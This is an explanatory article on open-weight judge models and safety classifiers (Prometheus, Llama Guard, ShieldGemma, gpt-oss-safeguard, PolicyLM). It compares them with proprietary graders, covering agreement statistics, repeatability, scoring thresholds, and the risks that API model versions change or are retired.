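# Open-weight judge models as controllable alternatives to proprietary graders

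## What a grader model does and what control over it means

A grader, or judge, is a language model that scores, compares or classifies the output of another model. Using a model this way is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Evaluators of AI systems use graders because chatbots answer in free text, which no answer key covers, and because human readers are slow and expensive. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, describes automated graders as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders.

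In a typical job, an evaluator must report how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The evaluator sends the chatbot 1,000 requests designed to provoke harm, collects the answers, and passes each one to a second model together with a policy that defines harm. The second model labels each answer "safe" or "unsafe". If it labels 60 of them "unsafe", the evaluator reports a harmful rate of 6 percent, possibly without anyone having read more than a handful of the answers.

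*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by the share of their answers that violate a written standard. It combines several grader models because human grading does not scale and is hard to make repeatable. The combined grader was the largest source of error its developers observed. The top grade allows at most 0.1 percent of answers to violate the standard, so a chatbot with no violations would miss it if the grader wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of its answers.

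The choice of grader can change which chatbot looks safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight graders on answers from two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under GCG, an automated attack that appends a computed string of characters to a harmful request. Human readers counted 4.2 percent of the attacks on Llama-2 and 5.0 percent of those on Llama-3 as successful, which is no real difference. A downloadable classifier from the HarmBench project gave 4.4 and 1.9 percent, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, the opposite ranking. Such reversals are not the rule, and an evaluator who runs only one grader cannot notice them. Six of the eight graders put the two models within one percentage point of each other, and the HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

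### Three formats, and two ways to get a grader

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2024) describes grading as a pipeline. The evaluator combines the text to be graded with a context, usually a prompt template containing the instructions. The model computes a probability for each possible continuation and generates a verdict. Software then extracts the score or label from the verdict.

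The verdict usually takes one of three forms. In rubric scoring, the grader assigns a number, say from 1 to 5, using written criteria for each level. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In classification, it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text breaks a safety policy. A grader trained to answer that question is called a safety classifier. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models' judgments match people's more closely on pairwise choices than on scores. Pairwise comparison would not help the evaluator with the 1,000 answers, because it can show which of two chatbots is worse but cannot produce a rate.

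Any of these graders can be proprietary or open-weight. A proprietary grader runs on its owner's servers, and the evaluator sends it text and receives text back through an interface called an API. The owner does not release the weights, which are the billions of trained numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can download an open-weight grader and run it under the terms of its licence. Well-known examples are Prometheus, a judge for rubric scoring and comparison, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. An open-weight model is usually less open than an open-source one, because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

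### How well does a grader agree with people?

Before trusting a grader, an evaluator has people label a sample of answers and compares. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which grader and humans give the same label. It misleads badly when one label is rare, as harmful answers usually are. Suppose people have labelled all 1,000 answers, with this result:

| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
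|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Humans: safe | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Grader and humans agree on 930 answers, or 93 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck if each kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels but handed them out at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.93, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Humans label 5 percent of the items "unsafe" and the grader labels 6 percent "unsafe", so by chance both would label 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 of the items "unsafe" and 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893 "safe". Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.896, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

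A program that labeled all thousand items "safe" without reading them would reach 95 percent raw agreement here, higher than the grader's, but its kappa would be 0.

The totals are also misleading. The grader reports a harmful rate of 6 percent, close to the true 5 percent, yet it found only 20 of the 50 harmful answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that matching overall rates do not establish that a grader is correct, since it may disagree with the reference labels on individual answers. Sensitivity and specificity reveal the problem. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the grader flags, here 40 percent, and specificity is the share of safe answers it passes, here 96 percent.

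Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows this with examiners who rated 60 eyes as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88 percent), but because 52 of those 53 were "yes", kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the agreed cases to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with agreement still at 88 percent, raised kappa to 0.77. A kappa from a test set in which half the items are harmful is therefore not comparable with one from a set in which 5 percent are.

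Published agreement figures also need care because raw agreement and kappa may not cover the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with expert human choices. Raw agreement ran from 79 to 85 percent, but kappa ran from only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement cannot fully explain this gap, although they attribute it to that. They put chance agreement at about a third, at which 85 percent raw agreement would still give a kappa near 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human experts called ties. If the kappa includes them, which seems likely, much of the gap comes from counting different items.

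Because people disagree with each other, the level of agreement between human annotators is a sensible standard for a grader's agreement with humans. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of human annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, and the grader reached 0.71 with the humans. An overall figure can still hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which examined chatbot answers to users who show signs of psychosis, found an overall kappa of 0.56 between the model Kimi and the human consensus, but 0.34 on Kimi's worst criterion.

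### The same wrong answer every time

A grader's steadiness is a separate property from its agreement with people. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines two conditions for measuring steadiness. Under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and measurements are repeated over a short period. Under a reproducibility condition, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM recommends stating which conditions changed and which did not.

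A grader is repeatable if it gives the same score each time it runs on the same input with an unchanged setup. It is reproducible if it still gives that score after a change of operator, hardware or inference engine (the software that loads the weights and computes the output). It is valid if its score tracks the property it is meant to measure.

The chatbot might refuse a request for bomb-making instructions and mention explosives in its refusal. A grader that has learned to associate the word "explosives" with danger could label the refusal "unsafe". That label is wrong even if the evaluator gets it in all of a hundred runs (repeatability) and a colleague gets it with the same grader on different machines (reproducibility).

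This happens in practice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reports that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that human readers did not count as harmful. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Norman and colleagues found the same pattern in pairwise grading. Of their graders, Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, agreed with itself most across repeated runs, with a score of 0.992, but also had the worst position bias. Over pairs shown in both orders, it favoured one position about 69 percent of the time, whereas an unbiased grader would pick each position half the time.

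A constant error does less damage if it affects every chatbot equally. *AILuminate* uses a grader that deliberately errs towards "unsafe", but most of its grades compare a chatbot with reference systems scored by the same grader, which cancels much of the bias. Errors that cluster by subject don't cancel in this way. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and 14 of the 16 were misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. A chatbot whose main weakness was misinformation would look safer under that classifier than it is, and repeating the test would not correct the error.

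Some evaluators therefore check a grader's consistency and correctness together. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepted a grader only if its kappa with human labels was at least 0.70 and people rejected no more than 15 percent of its "lie" labels. GPT-5.1 passed with a kappa of 0.815, and its labels were inconsistent only once over three runs. The check covered 60 items, a large enough sample to catch a bad grader but probably too small to tell two good ones apart.

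### Five capacities

People who recommend open weights often use "control" over a grader to mean several things at once. Splitting the term into five capacities helps, because an evaluator can have some without the others.

One form of control is knowing exactly which model did the grading. Someone who holds the files can compute a revision hash, a fingerprint that changes if any file changes. An API user has only a model name and whatever version information the company provides, and Norman and colleagues caution that hosted models can change without notice. If the grader changes, the scores may change even when the answers being graded stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the problem that an accuracy figure alone cannot show whether the new grader is more capable or differently biased,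 or whether the software is reading its output differently.

Control over a grader also includes keeping it available. An evaluator who wants to compare next year's chatbot with this year's will still need the old grader next year. If a company retires a model from its API, evaluators can no longer use it there, even if they recorded its exact name and version. A stored copy of a model's weights remains usable as long as there is hardware and software that can run it.

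Having the same model files helps an evaluator reproduce a score but does not guarantee it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. One cause is batching, in which a server processes several requests together. Evaluators who run their own models have to deal with this problem themselves. NAAIMES also warns that self-hosting carries a particular risk of "degraded" models, whose behaviour changes because of software bugs, wrongly formatted prompts or quantization (storing or computing the weights with fewer bits).

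APIs most visibly restrict users' ability to inspect how a score arose. Before a grader prints "Yes" or "No", it computes a number for each word it could print. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used those numbers to calculate a probability of harm for every answer, which separates a verdict at 51 percent from one at 99 percent. Norman and colleagues had to drop a plan to test whether their graders' confidence matched their accuracy, because most providers do not release the probabilities. Someone with the weights can also examine the model's internal computations, though even a full record of them would be far from enough to explain the verdict.

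Finally, an evaluator may want to modify the grader. MLCommons took open safety classifiers and trained them further on answers that three human raters had each labelled. It also added an adjustable threshold to trade missed harms against false alarms. An API user can rewrite the prompt, but can retrain the model only if the company offers that service. A retrained model is a new grader, so the old validation results do not carry over to it.

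### What a testing laboratory must do with its equipment

Laboratories that test water or steel have faced similar questions about their instruments for decades. *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (ISO/IEC 17025, 2017) counts software as equipment if it can influence results. Clause 6.4.4 requires the laboratory to verify that equipment meets specified requirements before it enters or returns to service. Two later clauses, set out in *6.4 Equipment*, are the closest to the concerns about graders. Clause 6.4.12 requires practicable measures to prevent unintended adjustments from invalidating results, and clause 6.4.13 requires records of each item's identity, "including software and firmware version".

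A grader that its owner can update without notice fits badly with the last two. But clause 6.4.2 allows a laboratory to use equipment outside its permanent control if the laboratory ensures that the equipment still meets the requirements. By analogy, an evaluator could use an API grader and have it rescore an anchor set, a fixed set of items with trusted labels, before each round of testing. That evaluator would come closer to meeting the verification clause than one who downloaded an open model and never checked it. None of these clauses requires the laboratory to inspect the instrument's internals or modify it.

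ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification from validation, which adds that the specified requirements must suit the intended use. In its example, a laboratory may validate a method for measuring nitrogen in water separately for use on human serum. Similarly, a grader validated on English chatbot answers needs separate validation for Hindi or for a coding agent's logs.

AI evaluation has no comparably settled rules. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about the US standards agency's 2026 draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

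### The case for each side

People who favour open judges argue first that they are transparent, since anyone can rerun an evaluation with a public grader and dispute individual labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* uses open models for this reason, "so the work reproduces at no cost". Supporters also say that a downloaded version stays fixed until its holder changes it, and that it is cheap to run. But a proprietary model can be just as cheap. In the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues collected, the open-weight GPT-oss 120B and the proprietary GPT-4o-mini both cost $0.15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5.00. A grader built from open models is not always transparent either. MLCommons built its grader partly from open models but keeps the exact combination secret, so that a developer cannot use it as a filter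 to earn a perfect score.

The case for frontier graders, those built on the most capable models available, starts with accuracy. A grader that misses harmful answers produces wrong scores even if it is fixed and inspectable. On JudgeBench, a harder test whose labels record objective correctness, the two graders with the highest kappa in Norman and colleagues' study were both proprietary. But larger, more general models are not always more accurate. OpenAI found that its open-weight safety models beat its much larger gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once, a result that its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* calls "especially surprising".

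A single proprietary frontier model can also grade both medical advice and computer code, whereas the AILuminate developers concede that training a grader for one benchmark makes it much less useful elsewhere. The company that provides the proprietary model buys the hardware, fixes the software and replaces the model when a better one is ready. For a small team without engineers, that may be reason enough to choose a proprietary grader, although replacing the model can also change the team's scores.

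## How open judges and safety classifiers produce a verdict

Most open graders begin with the same computation. Software splits the prompt, including the text under review, into tokens. For every token that could come next, the model computes a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the verdict takes more than one word, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the computation. The designs differ mainly in how much the grader writes. Prometheus writes a paragraph of feedback before its verdict, Llama Guard writes a word, and some models from late 2026 write nothing.

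### Rubric judges: Prometheus and Prometheus 2

In 2023 the usual rubric grader was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It was expensive, and its users had no control over version changes. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open replacement from Meta's Llama-2-Chat, with versions of 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a chatbot explains photosynthesis to a seven-year-old. Prometheus takes four inputs: the instruction the chatbot received, the chatbot's answer, a rubric for scores from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. It first writes feedback, which might say that the answer uses "chlorophyll" without explaining it. It then writes a fixed marker phrase and a whole-number score. The evaluator's software finds the marker and reads the score after it.

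With a reference answer, the grader can compare the response to it instead of solving the task, but the score then depends on whoever wrote the reference. A correct response that uses an unusual approach may lose points because it differs from the reference. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for at least three of the four scoring benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used.

The score also depends on the feedback, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the first sentence of feedback mentions a flaw, a low score becomes more likely. Sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities can therefore produce different feedback, and a different score, from the same four inputs.

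GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the training data for Prometheus. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000. It then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, which gave 100,000 answers with feedback. The researchers gave GPT-4 a target score and had it write an answer that would deserve that score, instead of having it grade existing answers. A 3 in this data is therefore what GPT-4 wrote when asked for a middling answer. The set holds 20,000 answers at each score so that Prometheus would not learn to favour one score.

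The first Prometheus could only score single answers. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, added pairwise comparison by training two separate models and merging them. For the pairwise model they reused the old data. Five answers to an instruction make ten possible pairs, the existing scores show which answer in each pair is better, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two. The simplest way to merge the models is to take a weighted average of every parameter:

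θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

Here θ_d and θ_p are the parameters of the scoring model and the pairwise model, and α is the share given to the scoring model. If a parameter is 0.20 in the scoring model and 0.30 in the pairwise model, an α of 0.5 makes it 0.25 in the merged one. Averaging makes sense because both models start from the same base model, so each parameter has a counterpart. The released models, built on Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly discards some of the changes that training made to each model and scales up the rest before averaging.

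Merging worked better than training one model on both kinds of data. With Mixtral as the base, the merged model's scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's, against 0.595 for the jointly trained model and 0.625 for a model trained only on scoring. Averaging alone does not seem to explain the gain, because merging two scoring models that differed only in their random starting point gave slightly worse results than using a single one. The researchers do not have a theory of why mixing the formats helps. Because of the merge, a 1-to-5 score from Prometheus 2 depends partly on data about pairwise choices, even if the evaluator never uses the pairwise mode.

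Prometheus 2 can only score a single answer or choose the better of two. Its pairwise mode must name a winner, so to allow ties the researchers scored both answers separately and counted equal scores as a tie. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone who needs a ten-point scale or a checklist may need a different judge, because a model trained on one or two formats loses flexibility.

### Safety classifiers that answer in one word

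A safety classifier writes less text than a judge model to give its verdict. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B to read a task description, a numbered list of hazard categories, a conversation and a note on the output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second.

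The task description specifies whether the model should judge the user or the chatbot, and the two verdicts can differ. In the developers' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the criminal planning category.

Meta's in-house red team, which tests models by trying to make them misbehave, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. Inan and colleagues then altered some of the training examples to make the verdict depend on the category list, sometimes by removing every category that a text violated and changing its label to "safe". The model thus learned to label bomb-building instructions "unsafe" when the list includes weapons and "safe" when no listed category covers them. An evaluator who deletes or rewrites a category is in effect using a different grader, although the weights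 and their revision hash stay the same.

Llama Guard's dataset had 4,292 responses labeled as criminal planning but only 96 labeled as suicide and self-harm, and the developers kept a quarter of the data for testing. For self-harm, the model probably relies more on Llama 2's earlier training and the wording of the category than on examples.

An evaluator can also get a numeric score from Llama Guard by reading the probability of the first word it outputs. To score a single hazard, the evaluator lists only that hazard in the prompt.

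Google built its ShieldGemma models around this kind of score. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all trained from the company's open-weight Gemma 2. The prompt contains a single policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of "Yes" when only those two tokens count. If z_Yes and z_No are the two logits, softmax gives:

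P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_Yes − z_No)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. An evaluator chooses a threshold and flags every text whose probability is at or above it. The table shows the resulting labels for a few gaps under two thresholds.

| Logit gap (Yes minus No) | P(Yes) | Label at threshold 0.50 | Label at threshold 0.60 |
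|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.498 | no violation | no violation |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | violation | no violation |
| 0.40 | 0.599 | violation | no violation |
| 0.41 | 0.601 | violation | violation |
| 2.00 | 0.881 | violation | violation |

A threshold of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 0.405. If a small numerical change moves a text's gap from 0.40 to 0.41, the label flips even though the probability barely changes. The same change would not flip the label of the text in the last row. How often labels flip therefore depends on how many texts lie close to the threshold.

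If the software always prints the more likely of the two words, an evaluator who reads only that word is using a threshold of 0.50 and cannot change it. The scores must be calibrated for a P(Yes) of 0.60 to mean that 60 percent of texts with that score are harmful, and the evaluator has to check the calibration against human labels.

ShieldGemma's full formula has two more settings. One is a temperature, T, which divides the logits and so moves every score towards or away from 0.5. The other, α (unrelated to the α of Prometheus 2), adds a constant to both words' likelihoods. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 3 percent, "No" 2 percent, and tokens that are not an answer the other 95 percent. The plain formula returns 0.60. An α of 0.05 changes the score to (0.03 + 0.05) / (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.10), or about 0.53, which better reflects how little probability the model gave to either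 answer. Google's tests used the plain formula, with T at 1 and α at 0.

To check a text against several policies, the evaluator runs ShieldGemma once per policy and takes the highest probability. Adding a policy can raise this combined score but never lower it. If each of six policies wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe texts, and the errors were independent, the combined check would wrongly flag 5.9 percent. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still grow with the number of policies.

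Google's Gemini wrote most of ShieldGemma's training texts. An earlier Gemma model helped to choose which texts to label, favouring those that were hardest for it to classify. Three human raters labelled each one, and the majority decided the label. Google used 10,500 of these texts for training and kept 4,500 for testing.

These classifiers are now old, and their successors vary. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it does not replace the original for text. Llama Guard has grown to 12 billion parameters in its fourth version. *CoPE-B-A4B*, a page from the moderation-tool company Zentropi, compares that version with the company's own newer classifier, also called CoPE-B-A4B. This classifier reads a policy and a text and prints "1" if any part of the policy applies or "0" if none does. Its weights take up about 52 gigabytes and fit on one large data-centre GPU.

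Mistral has a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which FriendliAI hosts. Like ShieldGemma, it gives a yes-or-no answer and has an adjustable threshold, but it accepts free-form policies, covers images as well as text, and supports twelve languages.

### Classifiers that reason about a written policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts models that follow a developer's own policy with "prebaked" ones such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose definitions of harm are built in. The distinction is useful but too sharp, because the older models can also read an unfamiliar policy. Inan and colleagues had some success giving Llama Guard new categories in the prompt without retraining it, and Google tested ShieldGemma on one dataset with OpenAI's definitions in place of its own. But each older model was trained on a single set of rules, and it may still apply those rules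 where the new policy differs.

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, named 20b and 120b for their approximate billions of parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained both from its open-weight gpt-oss models and released them in October 2025. The developer writes the policy and supplies it together with the text. The model then writes out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that leads to the label. Under a policy that allows a chatbot to name medicines but not to recommend doses, the reasoning might find the sentence that mentions 400 milligrams, decide whether it is a recommendation, and only then arrive at "violation".

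Someone who has the weights can read all of this reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists low, medium and high settings for how much the model reasons. The setting is part of the grader, so a team that validates the model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money has not validated the grader it is using.

Reasoning makes the score harder to interpret as a probability. ShieldGemma's two logits summarise its whole judgment of the text, whereas a reasoning classifier's final logits mostly reflect a conclusion it has already written. Its final probability will therefore often be close to 0 or 1, even when the case is difficult, and a second run might reason differently and end with equal confidence in the opposite label. An evaluator can measure this uncertainty by running the model several times and counting the verdicts, which takes several times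 the compute.

The order of explanation and verdict also matters. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) first prompts a model for its moderation decision, then uses a further message to request two or three sentences of explanation and exact quotations from the policy. Because the decision comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. The quotations are still useful because a text search can confirm that they appear in the policy. In Prometheus and gpt-oss-safeguard, the explanation comes first and does influence the verdict, although it may still leave out something that mattered.

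Smaller models now offer reasoning as an option. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* presents a 4-billion-parameter classifier from November 2025, built on Google's Gemma 3, with an optional reasoning mode. Kuo (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, introduces models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, including a variant that reasons before answering only when its confidence is low.

Kuo trained that variant with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the model's stated probability matches how often it is right. Kuo also penalised very long reasoning. On pairs of questions that differ in one decisive detail, the reasoning variant beat the instant one by 11.5 to 18.4 percentage points. But for a text near the boundary of "confident", a small numerical change between setups could switch the response from an instant answer to a reasoned one, which is a second way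 such a change can alter the score.

### Decision models

A decision model scores each answer on a fixed list and writes no text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes that a company has charged them twice and that they need a refund today. The company needs to know which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. A language model could write out the answers, but the company doesn't need them in written form.

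*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi, in October 2026. The model reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories in one pass. Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat, where a generative model that takes seconds per message is too slow. The same speed would help an evaluator with millions of answers to grade.

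Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes how Musubi's smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, computes its scores. The software places a marker before each category in the policy and puts the text under review at the end. The model turns the whole string into one list of numbers per token and computes each category's probability from the list at that category's marker. The larger PolicyLM may work differently.

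PolicyLM-1B's verdicts depend on more than its weights. The software must reproduce the input format exactly, because a different layout shifts the scores. The threshold matters even more. For user-written policies, the default is 0.115, and a higher threshold of 0.435 is meant to reduce false alarms. A text whose highest category score is 0.20 is a violation at the default but acceptable at 0.435. It would also pass at 0.50, which a newcomer would probably choose, but Baseten warns that this threshold misses too many violations. Musubi's software checks on loading that the weights match the threshold file, a sensible precaution for any grader that relies on one.

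PolicyLM-1B also responds poorly to small changes in the policy. Its verdict depends mostly on the text being judged and little on the details of each clause, so editing one rule may not change the verdict. An evaluator who adds an exception for medical advice could get nearly the same scores as before and wrongly conclude that the exception doesn't matter.

Zentropi says it trained an open-weight decision model to address this weakness. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes training the model with contradictory policies, so that the right label depends on the policy as well as the text. On Zentropi's own policy-following benchmark, the model scored 0.766, against 0.634 for CoPE-B-A4B. Like PolicyLM, it answers questions about many policies in one pass.

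When an ordinary language model answers several questions in one prompt, its answer about hate speech can influence its answer about harassment. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, but it still suggests asking again about low-confidence cases one at a time when accuracy matters most, which implies that some influence remains. An evaluator who wants comparable scores from year to year should therefore keep the whole set of questions fixed, including those whose answers do not appear in the results.

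The list of permitted answers can also affect the verdict. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), which calls decision models "System One models", separately varies the written policy, the earlier moderation decisions supplied as examples, and the restrictions on which answers the model may give. A model that must choose between "allow" and "remove" has to give borderline texts one of those two labels. If it could also answer "send to a human", it would give some of them that label instead, and the measured violation rate would change.

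### General open models with a grading prompt

An evaluator can also prompt a general open-weight model to grade instead of using a specialised judge. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared Prometheus 2 with general models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that software often could not extract a score from the general models' output. To make the comparison fair, the researchers reran these models until a score appeared, which they call impractical for regular use. Rerunning may also have skewed the results, because the outputs that followed the format are not necessarily typical of the model's judgments.

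Newer software can prevent malformed verdicts by allowing only tokens that fit a required format, a feature usually called structured output. This guarantees that the evaluator gets a label, but not that the label reflects what the model would otherwise have written. In the case where "Yes" has a 3 percent probability and "No" has 2 percent, if the model was about to write "The request is ambiguous", the required format would instead produce a "Yes" that looks like any other.

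General models now do much of the work that Prometheus once did. The open graders in Norman and colleagues' 2026 comparison included Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss 120B, neither of which is a specialised judge. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared open models with human moderators on the social network Bluesky and concluded that the models can support moderation on consumer-grade hardware without sending private posts to another company.

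A general model depends on its prompt for the grading behavior that Prometheus and ShieldGemma learn in training. Changing the rubric's wording, the examples or the order of the criteria may change the scores, so the prompt and its template need version numbers as much as the weights do.

### Whose standards the judge applies

A judge that learns from a proprietary model's output also learns that model's standards. Prometheus learned what a 2 or a 4 looks like from answers that GPT-4 wrote to fit those scores. If GPT-4 scored confident but wrong answers too high, Prometheus probably does too. The researchers kept the length of the reference answers even across scores so that the model would not learn to reward length, but they could correct only for biases they knew about.

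This inheritance is harder to show in the results. On FLASK, a benchmark with both human and model scores, the larger Prometheus 2 correlated at 0.659 with GPT-4 but only 0.555 with people, which is consistent with imitating its teacher. But Mixtral, the model it started from, already agreed more with GPT-4 (0.483) than with people (0.420). Training raised both correlations and widened the gap modestly, from 0.06 to 0.10. The 13-billion-parameter version of the first Prometheus, which also learned from GPT-4, had almost no gap (0.462 against 0.449). Human scores also tend to be noisier than a model's, which lowers any correlation with them.

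An evaluator who owns a judge model's weights also keeps the standards the model learned in training. Prometheus's scores will continue to reflect a version of GPT-4's judgment from 2023, so the evaluator still depends on OpenAI's choices.

Human labels also reflect standards that can be just as particular. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, when a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also treat guns differently. Llama Guard's category covers help with crimes involving guns, such as buying one illegally, while ShieldGemma's policy on dangerous content lists "accessing or building firearms" without requiring that a crime be involved. A chatbot's explanation of how to buy a hunting rifle legally could therefore pass Llama Guard and fail ShieldGemma, with both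 classifiers working as their developers intended.

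## What happens to scores when the grader's version changes

A company that rents out a grader can replace it without changing the name the evaluator's software requests. The clearest example is an alias, a name that the company points at whichever model it currently prefers. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new version on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An evaluator who graded with chat-latest from early June to the end of November would have used at least five versions under one name. OpenAI recommends other models than chat-latest for production use. Google Cloud has similar aliases that always point to the newest stable version of a model.

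The usual way to avoid this is to request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The date identifies one release, but the user cannot check that the weights and software behind it stay the same. Many newer names have no date. On 25 September 2026, three days after it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models read images. It announced the fix and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, but a customer who missed the announcement could not have learned of the change from the model's name, which stayed the same. The fix probably did not affect graders that read only text.

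In 2023, OpenAI introduced a partial remedy by adding a field called system_fingerprint to its API's responses. The field holds a code that changes when the company alters the setup behind the model. Users can tell from the code that something changed, but not what changed or whether it affects scores.

The available settings change too. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities, which a ShieldGemma-style score requires. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. An evaluator who moves to one of these models may have to change the grading method as well as the grader.

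### How much warning users get

Companies also retire models, usually with notice. The table gives the terms from OpenAI's and Google's documentation and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Company | Minimum notice | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | A shutdown date that software can look up; in some cases, paid dedicated access after shutdown |
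| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | An earliest possible retirement date for each active model; permanent storage of the weights |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Stable models "usually don't change" |

These commitments are useful. OpenAI gave users of GPT-5 and o3 the full six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and will not retire it before November 2027, which is long enough for many evaluation projects. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them online grows roughly in proportion to their number. It acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies" and hopes to make old models available again, but until then outside evaluators cannot use the stored weights.

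Notice periods have exceptions, and providers can change them. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice instead of the six months it promises for generally available models. Its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but its list of retirements gives no reason for this one. Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, subject to a footnote, in the August 2025 version of *Model Deprecations*, but now promises 60 days.

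A model's retirement date can also depend on the platform the evaluator uses. Amazon's Bedrock platform sets its own dates for Anthropic's models. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer's post on Google's forum, reports no shutdown date for that model on one Google platform and a date of 20 October 2026 on another.

An evaluator who fine-tuned a grader on OpenAI's platform loses it when OpenAI shuts down the base model. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs there. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation service, including its graders, to close on 30 November 2026, and directs users to a tool called Promptfoo.

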